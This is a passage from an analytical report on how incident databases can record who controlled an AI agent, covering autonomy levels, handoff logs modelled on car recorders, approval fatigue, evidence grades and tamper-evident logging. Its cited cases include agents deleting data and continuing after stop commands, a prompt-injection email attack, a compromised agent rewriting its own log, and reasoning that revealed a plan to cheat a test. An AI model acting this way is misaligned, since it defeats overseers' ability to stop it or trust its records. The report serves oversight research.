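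If the 139 incidents had the same mix of low and high as the whole set, two coders labeling at random in those proportions would agree about 55% of the time. A kappa of 0.95 then implies agreement on nearly 98% of the incidents, or about three disagreements in 139. That is high agreement, but the coders had developed the codebook together, so newcomers working from the written definitions would probably agree less often.

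Coders also agree more easily when there are only two bands. If one coder thinks the user approved a plan beforehand and the other thinks the user saw only a summary afterward, both enter "high", and the data doesn't show their disagreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these situations differ in what the user could still have stopped. The reports had too little detail to support a finer scale, and even careful coders cannot determine a setting that no source mentions.

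High agreement between coders does not prove that the labels are correct. Both read the same news stories, so if a story left out an approval, both would probably make the same mistake. Checking accuracy would require a sample of incidents for which the agent's logs were also available.

There is less evidence on how well coders agree when using the other scales. Two annotators classified each incident for CSET, but the AI Incident Database page that describes this procedure gives no agreement figure. Kumar and colleagues give none either. The nearest comparison is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), in which two Claude models coded incidents from three public databases, though not for autonomy. Across three runs, the models' kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided the AI system but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it. This is a bad sign for finer autonomy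 scales, because the deployer often chooses the autonomy settings, and coders who have trouble identifying the deployer will have more trouble finding out what the deployer allowed.

### Why harm shares by level mislead

The Registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. At the two lowest levels of autonomy, assistants and approval-gated copilots, 8% of these records involve realized harm. The share rises to 24% for semi-autonomous systems and to 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding that full autonomy makes an incident almost seven times as likely to cause harm, and the counts they publish show why. In the table below, "real use" combines attacks observed in the wild with failures that had no attacker, and "research" combines responsible disclosures of vulnerabilities with research demonstrations.

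| Records with realized harm | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| From real use | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| From research | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, nearly all the harm is in the second row. But the share of records that came from real use varies. From left to right it is 8%, 8%, 31% and 56%, very close to the harm shares. Each time someone publishes an assistant weakness that nobody is known to have exploited, the assistants' harm share falls, though no assistant has become safer. If researchers published 100 more harmless demonstrations against fully autonomous agents, the harm share for those agents would drop from 54% to 20%.

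Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be if every level had the same mix of sources. For the full catalog of 487 records, the adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise across the levels. They caution that some of these numbers are based on only one or two records, because the approval-gated group had almost no cases from real use.

The adjusted figures do not show that autonomy is harmless. If agents with more autonomy fail more often in real use because nobody is there to stop them, those failures would enter the Registry as records from real use, and holding the mix of sources constant would remove the effect that a researcher wanted to measure. Both the raw and adjusted shares describe only incidents that somebody made public. Neither includes cases where a person refused a dangerous request and nothing happened, which Kumar and colleagues say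 are seldom reported. Approval may therefore prevent a lot of harm without any record of it in the Registry.

### From shares to rates

To find out whether one autonomy setting is riskier than another, researchers need to know how much people use each one:

incident rate in a mode = incidents in that mode ÷ use in that mode

The choice of exposure measure can reverse the answer. In this invented example, one product offers two modes:

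| | A person approves each action | The agent runs without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Runs | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Actions | 2 million | 12 million |
| Hours | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 10 | 60 |
| Incidents per million actions | 10 | 5 |
| Incidents per 100,000 hours | 20 | 30 |

Running without approval is six times as risky per run as running with approval, but half as risky per action and one and a half times as risky per hour. All three figures are correct, so a company could advertise the one it prefers.

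A run lasts from the user's request until the agent stops. Counting runs suits someone deciding whether to hand over a task, because each run covers one task. But a run can be a single command or a day's work, and people tend to give longer jobs to an agent that doesn't need watching. The sixfold difference in the example is partly due to run length, since runs average 10 actions in one mode and 120 in the other.

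Actions are the closest equivalent to miles driven, but counting them all gives reading a file the same weight as deleting a database. An agent that broke the same work into smaller commands would also appear safer. It is better to count only actions that could cause the harm in question, and report, for example, data losses per million deletion commands. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential. With a fixed list that covered things like deletions, payments and publication, the agent would at least not have to make that judgment.

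Hours are easy to measure but suit agents poorly, because an agent can do great damage in seconds or spend an hour waiting for a program to finish. Ten agents working in parallel for an hour should count as ten agent-hours. Otherwise, the developer's incident rate will rise simply because its customers run more agents at once. For most purposes, the number of consequential actions seems the best main measure, with the number of runs reported alongside it.

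Whatever the measure of use, an incident rate has to assign modes the same way in its numerator and denominator. Suppose a session has 95 actions under manual approval and 5 in automatic mode, and the harm occurs under manual approval. If the database codes the session by its highest level, the incident counts against automatic mode, while 95 of the 100 actions count as manual use. This makes automatic mode look more dangerous than it is and manual approval look safer. The SGO's rule of entering the highest-level system engaged would cause the same problem for anyone who divided the reported crashes by miles driven in each mode.

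Even a correctly calculated rate doesn't isolate the effect of the autonomy setting, because users choose the setting. In Anthropic's data, very experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. A low rate in that mode might reflect their skill or people's choice to switch off approval for work they consider safe. Detection can also differ, because a person approving each step may notice and report damage that would go unseen in an unattended run. Comparing similar tasks by users of similar experience would help account for skill and task choice, but not for differences in detection.

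Only developers and large deployers can count runs or actions, and a public database cannot make them publish the totals. It can still record the product, version, date and mode in force when the harmful action occurred. If a developer later releases usage figures by mode, researchers could match old incidents to them.

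## Recording the handoff history

An accurate record of the autonomy setting at the moment of harm can still mislead if the setting changed just beforehand. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles in or beside the road. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

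Individual crashes may have differed, since the average would still be under a second if fifteen cars had given up control 0.7 seconds before impact and one had done so five seconds before. NHTSA did not suggest that Autopilot switched itself off to avoid blame. But a form that recorded only who was in control at impact would list the driver for a typical crash in this group, even though the driver had been in sole control for less time than most people need to notice a problem and brake.

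All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, where a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet in a second. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds, and Autopilot was driving for roughly seven of them. Eleven of the cars had detailed data, and none of their drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. An entry that covers only the moment of impact leaves out how long the automation was in control and that the driver took no evasive action. The SGO's 30-second rule keeps such crashes in the federal file, but the file doesn't include the order of events.

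### Recorders that log changes of control

Some regulators require a recorder built to answer this question. UNECE, the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, publishes Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane until the driver takes over. Under the 2023 text, each car must log these events, among others:

- Activation of the system.
- Deactivation, with the reason. The driver may have used the off switch, turned the steering wheel, or pressed a pedal while holding the wheel.
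- A takeover request, with the reason, such as a system failure or a driver who is unavailable or unbuckled.
- Any reduction or suppression of the driver's input.
- The start and end of an emergency maneuver.
- A detected collision.

Each entry gives the event, the reason, the date and the time to the second. Two events can fall within the same second, and Autopilot could easily disengage in the same second as the impact, so the log must also record the order of events.

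The reasons distinguish an attempt to take control from a successful one. If the driver brakes while holding the wheel, the system switches off. The regulation lists braking alone as a reason for a takeover request, so in that case the driver has intervened but the handoff is not complete.

After a crash, investigators must be able to retrieve at least the last 30 seconds of events before the car's crash recorder triggered. If there were none, they must be able to retrieve the last activation or deactivation of self-driving since the car was switched on. For a car that had been driving itself for an hour, they would find the activation from an hour earlier.

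Logs of this kind are small. A footnote to the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with about six months of use, or roughly 14 a day. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, contrasts these recorders with ordinary crash recorders, which usually save data only in severe crashes. A log of control changes is also useful for near misses.

Germany has had a similar duty in its road traffic law since 2017. Section 63a, as published by the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), requires cars with automated driving functions to store the position and time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. It does not require cars to record why control changed. Hoeren points out in a legal commentary, *§ 63a StVG und die Datenverarbeitung bei Kraftfahrzeugen*,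 that it also doesn't identify which person was driving. Similarly, an AI agent's log doesn't identify which person was in control if several employees share an account.

These recorders are meant to keep the question of who was in control separate from the question of who is liable. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a UN working party agreed that their main purposes are to monitor safety and to identify when the automation was in control. Courts and insurers may use the data, but settling liability is not the primary goal.

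UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. The resulting UN regulation is still a draft. Countries have six months from July 30 to object, and more than a fifth of them must object to block it (United Nations, 2026). Recorder guidance from 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, combines a log of control events with continuous measurements of the car's motion around a collision. The same combination would suit AI agents, because a short list of handoffs can cover a long period while a detailed action log covers only the moments around the harm.

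### Handoff events for AI agents

Pustozerova and colleagues argue that reports should describe an agent incident as a trajectory, meaning the series of steps that led to the harmful state. A trajectory can contain thousands of steps, but only a few of them change who is in control. Six types of event would cover most of these:

| Agent event | Closest event in a car | What to record |
|---|---|---|
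| Instruction | Activation | Who gave it and its exact wording |
| Permission change | None | The old and new settings, and who or what changed them |
| Approval request and answer | Takeover request and response | What the request showed, who or what answered, and how long the answer took |
| Delegation to a sub-agent | None | The task and the access that the agent passed on |
| Stop command | Attempted override | Who sent it, by what route, and whether it reached the agent |
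| Halt | Deactivation | What ended the activity: a person, an automated check, a fault or completion of the task |

Stop commands and halts need separate entries because an agent may keep running after a person tells it to stop. Each entry also has to identify the agent concerned. A driver who takes over from a car replaces it, but an agent that starts a sub-agent may keep working alongside it, and a stop command that reaches the original agent may not reach the sub-agent.

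Pustozerova and colleagues also want reports to include what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to save a false rule on Monday and the agent acts on it on Friday. Friday's log would show no outside instruction, so the history also needs Monday's memory entry.

Clocks can disagree across the systems involved. If a user's phone runs ten seconds slow, a stop command sent five seconds after a deletion will appear to come five seconds before it, and the agent will seem to have ignored the command. A record should therefore state which system supplied each timestamp. Where the order is uncertain, it is better to enter "order unknown" than to sort the events by timestamp.

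### One incident under three recording rules

In this invented example, an employee of an online shop asks an agent to refund everyone who bought a recalled kettle. The last column counts the actions of the agent and its sub-agent together.

| Time | Event | Actions so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Instruction: the employee sets the task. A person must approve every payment. | 0 |
| 10:04:00 | Approval and permission change: the employee approves the first ten refunds and ticks "don't ask again". | 20 |
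| 10:05:00 | Delegation: the agent starts a sub-agent to list the remaining customers. Within seconds, the sub-agent saves a list of people who bought a different model. | 25 |
| 10:16:20 | Permission change and approval request: a spending limit blocks the next payment and turns approvals back on. The request reads "Continue refunds? 400 customers". | 140 |
| 10:16:30 | Approval: the employee clicks "yes". | 140 |
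| 10:16:32 | Harm: the first wrong refund goes out. Five more follow every second. | 141 |
| 10:16:52 | Stop command: the employee notices the mistake and tells the agent to stop. | 241 |
| 10:17:32 | Halt: the payments end when the employee revokes the agent's access to the bank account. | 441 |

Three recording rules would give three very different accounts of these seventeen and a half minutes:

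| Rule | Entry | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| State at the moment of harm | Manual approval, given by a person | The employee made a careless mistake |
| Highest autonomy in the last 30 seconds | Payments without approval | Nobody was supervising the agent |
| Full sequence | All eight events | The sub-agent chose the wrong model, the request did not show the model, and the stop command failed |

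Both short entries are true. A person did approve the refunds, and the agent was allowed to pay without asking until 12 seconds before the harm. But the fixes these entries suggest would not have helped much. A shop that read the first might retrain its employee, and one that read the second might forbid automatic payments. Even if approvals had been on throughout, the employee would still have seen a four-word request that didn't mention the model.

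Researchers can also work out the other two entries from the full sequence, but they can't reconstruct the sequence from either of those entries. The disadvantage is that the full sequence takes more effort to collect. Someone filling in a public database from news stories may know only two of the eight events, so the form has to accept an incomplete sequence and show where the gaps are. Otherwise, an unrecorded approval request will look like one that never happened.

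### Counting from the last human input

A record of the refund case could include the time and the number of actions between the last human input and the harm. The last input was the click at 10:16:30, two seconds and one action before the first wrong refund. By this measure, the agent appears closely supervised. The previous input, at 10:04:00, came 12 minutes 32 seconds and 121 actions before that refund, and the original instruction came 16 minutes 32 seconds and 141 actions before it.

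The figure for the last input is worth keeping because recording it requires no judgment. But an agent that asks for confirmation just before every payment will always score well on it, no matter how long it has worked unobserved. A second field for the longest stretch without human input would correct for this. In the example, it would be 12 minutes 30 seconds and 120 actions.

### The time available to intervene

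A person can prevent harm only if there is time to act between the first sign of the problem and the harm itself:

time available = time the harm took effect − time a person could first have seen the problem

In a later analysis from the Tesla investigation, NHTSA estimated how long the hazard had been visible before 109 crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%) and for less than two seconds in eight. In a partly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. Most drivers therefore had more time than they used. To show this, an incident database would need one field for the time available and another for when the person first responded.

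For agents, "could first have seen" can mean when the evidence first existed or when the system showed it to someone, and a schema should record both times. In the refund example, anyone who opened the sub-agent's file after 10:05, about eleven and a half minutes before the first payment, would have found the wrong model, but the agent never showed the employee the list. Counting from when the evidence first existed gives a generous estimate of the time available, since few people check files they have no reason to doubt.

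The employee lacked information but was under less time pressure than the timestamps suggest. The agent would have waited for an answer, so the employee could have spent an hour on the request instead of ten seconds.

Other agents leave users almost no time to intervene. Wang and colleagues report that a Cursor agent deleted the database and backups of a company called PocketOS in roughly nine seconds while doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing changes. On average, the Tesla drivers could have seen the scene ahead for slightly less time than that, but they were supposed to be watching the road. A user who has given an agent a routine task may be looking at something else. Even a user who was watching would have had to understand the command and find a way to cancel it within nine seconds.

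A better chance to prevent the deletion came earlier. The agent used an access token for Railway, a cloud hosting service. Somebody had issued the token for managing domain names, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data. Limiting the token's permissions would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to react quickly. A history covering only the nine seconds would record how fast the agent acted but omit the permission that made the deletion possible.

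Sometimes the first evidence appears only after the harm. Wang and colleagues also describe a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records in response to a deceptive request. The export required no approval and was logged only after the data had left, so staff had no time to intervene, however closely they watched the log.

### Stop commands that fail

Unlike the staff at the financial firm, the Meta director whose OpenClaw agent was deleting her email saw the problem early enough to act. But the stop commands she sent from her phone failed, and she had to end the process at her computer. The deletions made before then could not be undone.

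A record with only the final state would show that the user stopped the agent, which sounds like successful oversight. The full sequence would show that the user repeatedly failed to stop it before succeeding another way. Wang and colleagues originally grouped such cases with those in which nobody had time to act, but then separated them because the users had different options in each. The remedy for the PocketOS deletion is tighter access or an enforced delay before destructive commands, while the remedy for the inbox deletion is a stop button that works from a phone.

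To measure how badly a stop command failed, investigators need to know how much harm came after it. In the refund example, the agent had sent 101 wrong refunds when the employee first told it to stop, and it sent another 200 before it halted. The failed stop therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Investigators can't calculate the same split for the inbox from Wang and colleagues' account, which gives the number of deleted emails but not how many remained when the user first intervened.

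The history should continue past the first harm because, while a collision is usually over within seconds, an agent can keep causing damage until something stops it. Wang and colleagues cite an Australian telecommunications firm whose software kept sending technicians out by mistake despite the staff's attempts to stop it. Even halting the software would not have recalled the technicians already on the road. A schema therefore needs to record both when the agent stopped and when its effects stopped, if those times are known.

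### How far back to look

The lookback window is the period before the harm for which a record must state who was in control. A window set by time is the easiest to apply because logs usually contain times, everyone understands them, and two coders using the same log will choose the same starting point. A fixed period also leaves a company less room to choose a starting point that favors it.

Agents work at such different speeds that no single recording window suits them all. In Anthropic's data, the median stretch without human input lasted about 45 seconds. If harm occurred at the end of each stretch, a 30-second window would miss the last human input in more than half the cases. A window that included it in 99.9% of cases would have to be longer than 45 minutes, and a fast agent might perform thousands of actions in that time.

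A window based on the number of actions adjusts for speed and ignores time spent waiting for a program to finish. The last 50 actions might cover three seconds of a fast agent's work and an hour of a slow one's. However, a trivial action takes up as much of the window as an important one. An agent that reads many small files would push important events out of the window faster than one that reads a few large ones. In the refund example, the last 50 actions before the harm begin at about the 92nd action, long after the employee ticked "don't ask again" and the sub-agent chose the wrong model. Parallel sub-agents complicate the count further, because their actions may be unrelated.

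The third option is to go back to the last meaningful human decision. This comes closest to what investigators want, since it shows what a person last chose and what the agent did with that choice. But people could disagree about which decision was meaningful. A company that wanted to blame its employee could argue that the click at 10:16:30 was, which would shrink the window to two seconds. The employee could reply that the only meaningful decision was the original instruction. Coders would have to settle this dispute before they could start the record.

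A workable rule could avoid that argument by combining the three approaches:

1. Start with the instruction that the agent was carrying out, and list every handoff from then until it halted.
2. Add any older permission or saved instruction that the harmful action relied on, with its date and source.
3. List the agent's individual actions for the last 30 seconds before the harm or the last ten actions, whichever goes back further.

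Under this rule, the refund record would contain all eight events, and the PocketOS record would include the token, however old it was. Regulation 157 takes a similar approach, adding an older change of control when its fixed window would otherwise be empty. Listing the handoffs should also take little work, since the refund example has 441 actions but only seven handoff entries.

The rule works less well for agents that run for weeks. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock until the business went broke. The original instruction was three weeks old by then, and no single message explains the result. A coder would have to summarize most of the exchanges and choose a few to describe in full, and another coder might choose differently.

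A longer history also reveals more about the people in it, such as when they worked and how quickly they answered. Regulation 157 partly solves this problem for crash data. Where national law requires it, the data retrieved after a crash must leave out dates and clock times and give only the interval before the crash recorder triggered. A public AI incident database could likewise publish "approval, 2 seconds before the harm" and keep the clock time private.

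### Approvals without review

The history of the refund case contains two approvals, but neither proves that the employee reviewed anything. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. Suppose that one request in a hundred is dangerous and that people approve 99% of the safe ones. If they also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, 0.87% of approved requests will be dangerous, compared with 1% of all requests. If the refusal rate falls to 5%, as it did late in the testers' sessions, the figure is 0.96%. On these assumptions, knowing that an action was approved barely changes the chance that it was safe.

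The testers were not unusual. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to check automated recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny. The problem is worse when the system performs well, because people who rarely find a mistake are less prepared for one.

The Tesla investigation shows how supervision can appear to work when it doesn't. Of the crashes NHTSA examined beyond the original sixteen, 43 had detailed logs, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel during the last second before the crash. In the crashes with emergency and maintenance vehicles, nine of the eleven cars with detailed data gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none during that final use of Autopilot. NHTSA took this as a sign that drivers may have been complying with the monitoring system as designed.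 The system could detect hands on the wheel, but neither that nor a click on "approve" shows whether a person is ready to act.

Besides what the person could see, a database can record other facts that bear on whether they were paying attention:

- The time between the request and the answer.
- The number of requests that the person had already answered in the session.
- Whether the answer also changed the agent's permissions.

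Response time is an imperfect measure of how carefully a person reviewed a request. Someone who approves 900 words of code in two seconds cannot have read it all, but an expert might recognize a familiar one-line command almost at once, and a person who took five minutes might have been doing something else. The number of earlier requests is easier to interpret as a warning sign, because the testers refused less often as requests accumulated.

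The approval field also needs more values than "yes" and "no". Wang and colleagues list several ways an approval step can fail: the agent may skip it, it may be missing for the one operation that matters, or the agent may inherit the standing of the person who was supposed to give approval. Each should have its own value. If a person did approve, a further entry should state whether the request showed the harmful detail. The refund example would be recorded as "approved by a person, harmful detail not shown".

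Such an entry leaves open whether the employee was careless. NHTSA took a similar position on drivers who failed to supervise Autopilot, noting that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design. Developers can now foresee that people will approve requests without reading them. If an agent asks for permission fifty times an hour and a disaster follows one of the approvals, the number of requests is a possible cause and belongs in the record.

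## The evidence behind a control entry

An entry such as "approved by a person, harmful detail not shown" could come from a server's log, a company's press statement or the agent's own explanation. Readers should not trust these equally. The SGO's source field records only how a company first heard of a crash, so it doesn't show where a control entry came from. An agent schema should attach a source and a reliability grade to every control field.

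### Four grades

| Grade | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | A system recorded the fact as it happened | A mail server's entry for a delivered email |
| Documented | A document from before the incident, or written for another purpose, establishes it | A settings file that requires approval for payments |
| Alleged | Somebody asserted it afterward | A user's posts or a company's rebuttal |
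| Unknown | No available source covers it | Whether anyone approved Kiro's deletion |

The entry also has to name whoever wrote the log or made the allegation, because a log is not always more accurate than an allegation. Documents have a particular weakness because they describe what should have happened rather than what did. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organizational chart does not prove human oversight. Better evidence would identify the reviewer, the decisions that person could make, and what should have made them step in.

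Each field needs its own grade, rather than one grade for the whole incident, because the evidence can vary from field to field. In the Kiro outage, the evidence that the engineer had broad permissions comes from Amazon's statements, while the claim that Kiro chose the deletion comes from anonymous employees.

The Agent Incident Registry grades each record as a whole. Kumar and colleagues admitted a record only if they could retrieve a source and had a word-for-word quotation that established the event. They held back 52 leads that lacked this support. Of the 487 records they admitted, 457 have high confidence and 30 have medium, depending mostly on whether they could reach an original source, such as a vendor or a court, or only a secondary report. A record can therefore have high confidence even if its quotation has nothing to do with control. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a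 quotation proves only that a source made a claim.

The Registry's handling of missing facts is worth copying. For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources do not establish whether a safeguard held, and the Registry marks these as "unknown" instead of assuming that there was no safeguard. A schema could do the same for control fields and also separate "investigated, could not tell" from "nobody looked", as FARS does for fatal crashes.

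### What evidence exists and who holds it

Ezell and colleagues work backward from the possible causes of an incident to the information that would confirm them. They sort causes into three kinds, all of which appear in the invented kettle refunds:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. The shop's scaffolding produced an approval request that left out the kettle's model.
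- Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular use. The main agent received a list of the wrong customers.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The sub-agent confused two models of kettle. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think like people.

These findings are about cause, but much of the same evidence can also help show who was in control. The model's written reasoning, its actions, and the times and identifiers in its logs can help identify all three kinds of factor. The developer of a hosted product usually holds most of this evidence. The deployer has the permission records, and the user may have the only copy of some local settings. Banks, mail providers and cloud hosts keep their own records of what the agent did on their systems.

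Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence between a report and a fuller file for investigators:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts without sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components |
| System | Exact version, public documentation, harmless settings | Technical documentation and a history of changes |
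| Tools | Name, version and what the tool lets an agent do | Each use, any errors, and how the agent gained access |

The fact in the last cell belongs in the report. Whether an agent used its owner's password, the developer's password or its own account is central to determining who was in control, and a coded answer such as "user's credentials" does not reveal anything secret.

A control entry can also need less evidence than a finding of cause. For EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognized them and complied anyway. They would need the model's reasoning and Microsoft's internal documentation to tell. Either way, the email specified the action, so the control entry should be "attacker".

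Pustozerova and colleagues' paper gives a longer list, aimed at security incidents, to which 23 experts contributed. The right-hand column below adds the control question that each group helps to answer.

| Part of the agent | Elements to report | Control question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and its trajectory | Messages with the user; reasoning; origin of outside data; data read and written; theoretical and effective autonomy | Who chose the action, and how freely could the agent act? |
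| Capabilities | Trust boundaries; available tools; tools used, with inputs and responses; actions on the operating system; agent identity; delegation chain; authentication tokens | Whose access did the agent use, and who passed the task on? |
| Sub-agents and coordination | Planned and actual arrangement of agents; coordination protocols; messages between agents | Which agent acted? |

The list includes the arrangement of agents both as planned and as used, as it does for autonomy and tools. It has no separate element for approvals or stop commands. Some of these would appear among the messages, but a button click might not, so a control schema has to list approvals and stop commands explicitly.

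### How logs go wrong

The text that explains an agent's action may disappear before anyone looks for it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated context, the text given to the model, may exist only while the agent runs. Storage rules also limit how long text is kept. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its policies. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers could arrange for no storage at all. If a leak were discovered after six weeks, the investigator might have a record of the harmful action but not of the web page that prompted it.

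Logs can also have gaps from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and records what happened. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three, the harness rejected them and saved neither the model's reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or for an invalid argument left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, but the records looked complete. Such a gap could keep an incident coder from seeing that the agent had first tried to do something else.

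Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may also rewrite its log to hide what it did. Few products would reveal such tampering. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept a log designed to be append-only, but the harness wrote that log too.

Careful reading does not make up for this. When Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered versions and 10% of the originals. One AI model flagged 49% and 5%, respectively. Another flagged 85% of the altered versions but also 42% of the originals. The alterations were subtle by design, so clumsier ones would presumably be easier to spot.

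An agent's own account of its conduct should be graded "alleged", with the agent as the source, because it can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, gave Lemkin wrong advice about recovery. Written reasoning is more useful because it comes before the action, and Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which it revealed a plan to cheat on a test. But they also cite research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. A motive stated in the reasoning should therefore also be graded "alleged", even though the log establishes that the agent wrote it.

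Coders who use AI to summarize logs need to be especially careful. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had a harness add a sentence that the agent had never produced. When they asked one model what had happened, it repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

### Chained records

Tamper-evident logging makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a fingerprint, a number calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry alters its fingerprint and every one after it.

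A toy version needs only arithmetic. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last two digits. The first entry starts from zero. Suppose an employee approved 10 refunds, the agent made 45, and somebody later changes the approval to 45 to make the payments look authorized:

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The employee approves 10 refunds (changed to 45) | 10 | 45 |
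| The agent makes 45 refunds | 15 | 60 |
| The employee closes 1 account to the agent | 06 | 21 |

If the forger changes only the approval, its old fingerprint no longer matches. If the forger also recalculates all three fingerprints, the log passes its own check but ends in 21 instead of 06. Someone could detect that change only by comparing the log with a copy of the 06 kept outside the company.

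Real systems use much longer fingerprints, so that a forger cannot easily find a false entry with a matching one. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also includes each entry's position in the sequence, which exposes missing rows. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on digital timestamps, which predates AI agents. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) published the fingerprints on a public blockchain, so that two companies in a dispute would not have to agree on whom to trust with the copy. Publishing them cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, so expense is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected.

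Chaining cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether the software left something out. Dai and colleagues made a harness with a chained log omit or invent material in 28 runs, and the chain passed its check every time. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness.

### Comparing two records

The remedy that worked for Dai and colleagues was to keep a second record, outside the harness, of the harness's traffic with the model and the agent's effects on its surroundings. Comparing the two records showed which events had been left out of the harness's record and which had been made up. On one set of runs in a test environment, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In ordinary use, the second record could be the bank's list of payments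 or the mail provider's list of deliveries.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case of this kind. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, its policy requires a permission, approved beforehand, that names the recipient and the file. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log. Four emails turn out differently:

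- All three logs agree on the first, and a person had approved that recipient and attachment.
- For the second, the agent logged a click on "confirm" in its chat window, but the server issued no permission. If the server's log is complete, this email broke the policy.
- For the third, the server's log for that hour is lost. Nobody can tell whether a permission existed, and calling the email a violation would be a mistake.
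- The fourth appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. People may have used the same account, so the sender is unknown.

One unapproved email would refute the firm's claim, but confirming it would take a complete record of every email sent. Database editors should therefore be wary of general assurances like "our agent always asks first". Such an assurance could support an "alleged" entry for the permitted autonomy, but it is weak evidence that anyone approved the harmful action.

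Comparing logs also brings back the problem of mismatched clocks. The server logged the first email's approval only three seconds before the agent logged the email, so a small clock error could reverse their apparent order. Bindschaedler and colleagues number events as well as timestamping them, but one recorder's numbers can't be matched to another's. A shared reference helps more. The agent's entry cites the permission's number, which suggests that the permission already existed when the agent wrote the entry.

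### Detail and confidentiality

The logs that establish who was in control contain a lot that companies shouldn't publish. An email agent's log includes other people's emails, and its standing instructions may be a trade secret. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how an attacker could harm a company that has a duty to report, purely to expose its secrets. Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve this. An attacker who files nine of the ten reports in a category can subtract them from the published total to reveal the tenth.

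Pustozerova and colleagues suggest disclosing different levels of detail to the public, to people reproducing an incident and to courts. A public control record could contain the coded controller, the autonomy setting, the sequence of handoffs and the grade of each entry, while investigators would see the logs. But Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't check an analysis made in private, and that the officials who have access may lack the expertise. They propose partial releases or regular reports on trends.

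Chained logs allow finer tiers of access. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every event separately, so a company can unlock three events out of a thousand and prove that all three belong to the original log. But if the company chooses which events to unlock, it could leave out the one that matters, so investigators should get the full list of handoffs first. *aiAuthZ* also describes erasing the personal content of old entries while keeping the chain checkable.

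For public files, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narratives with categories broad enough that each contains a fair number of reports. Eight controllers, three autonomy settings and 20 industries make 480 combinations, so a database the size of the Registry would average about one record per combination. Anyone who followed the news could then identify many of the companies. Leaving out industry would give 24 combinations with about 20 records each, but researchers could no longer compare industries. Handoffs recorded as codes would also remain available if narratives were redacted as they have been in SGO reports.

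The EU's rules on aviation occurrences, which Pustozerova and colleagues recommend as a model, protect the people involved. They combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes. With AI agents, the person who most needs this protection is often the employee who clicked "approve". Removing that person's name is easy. The employee can be protected even when the employer is a large company whose identity is nearly impossible to hide after a well-known outage.

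### What the EU requires companies to log

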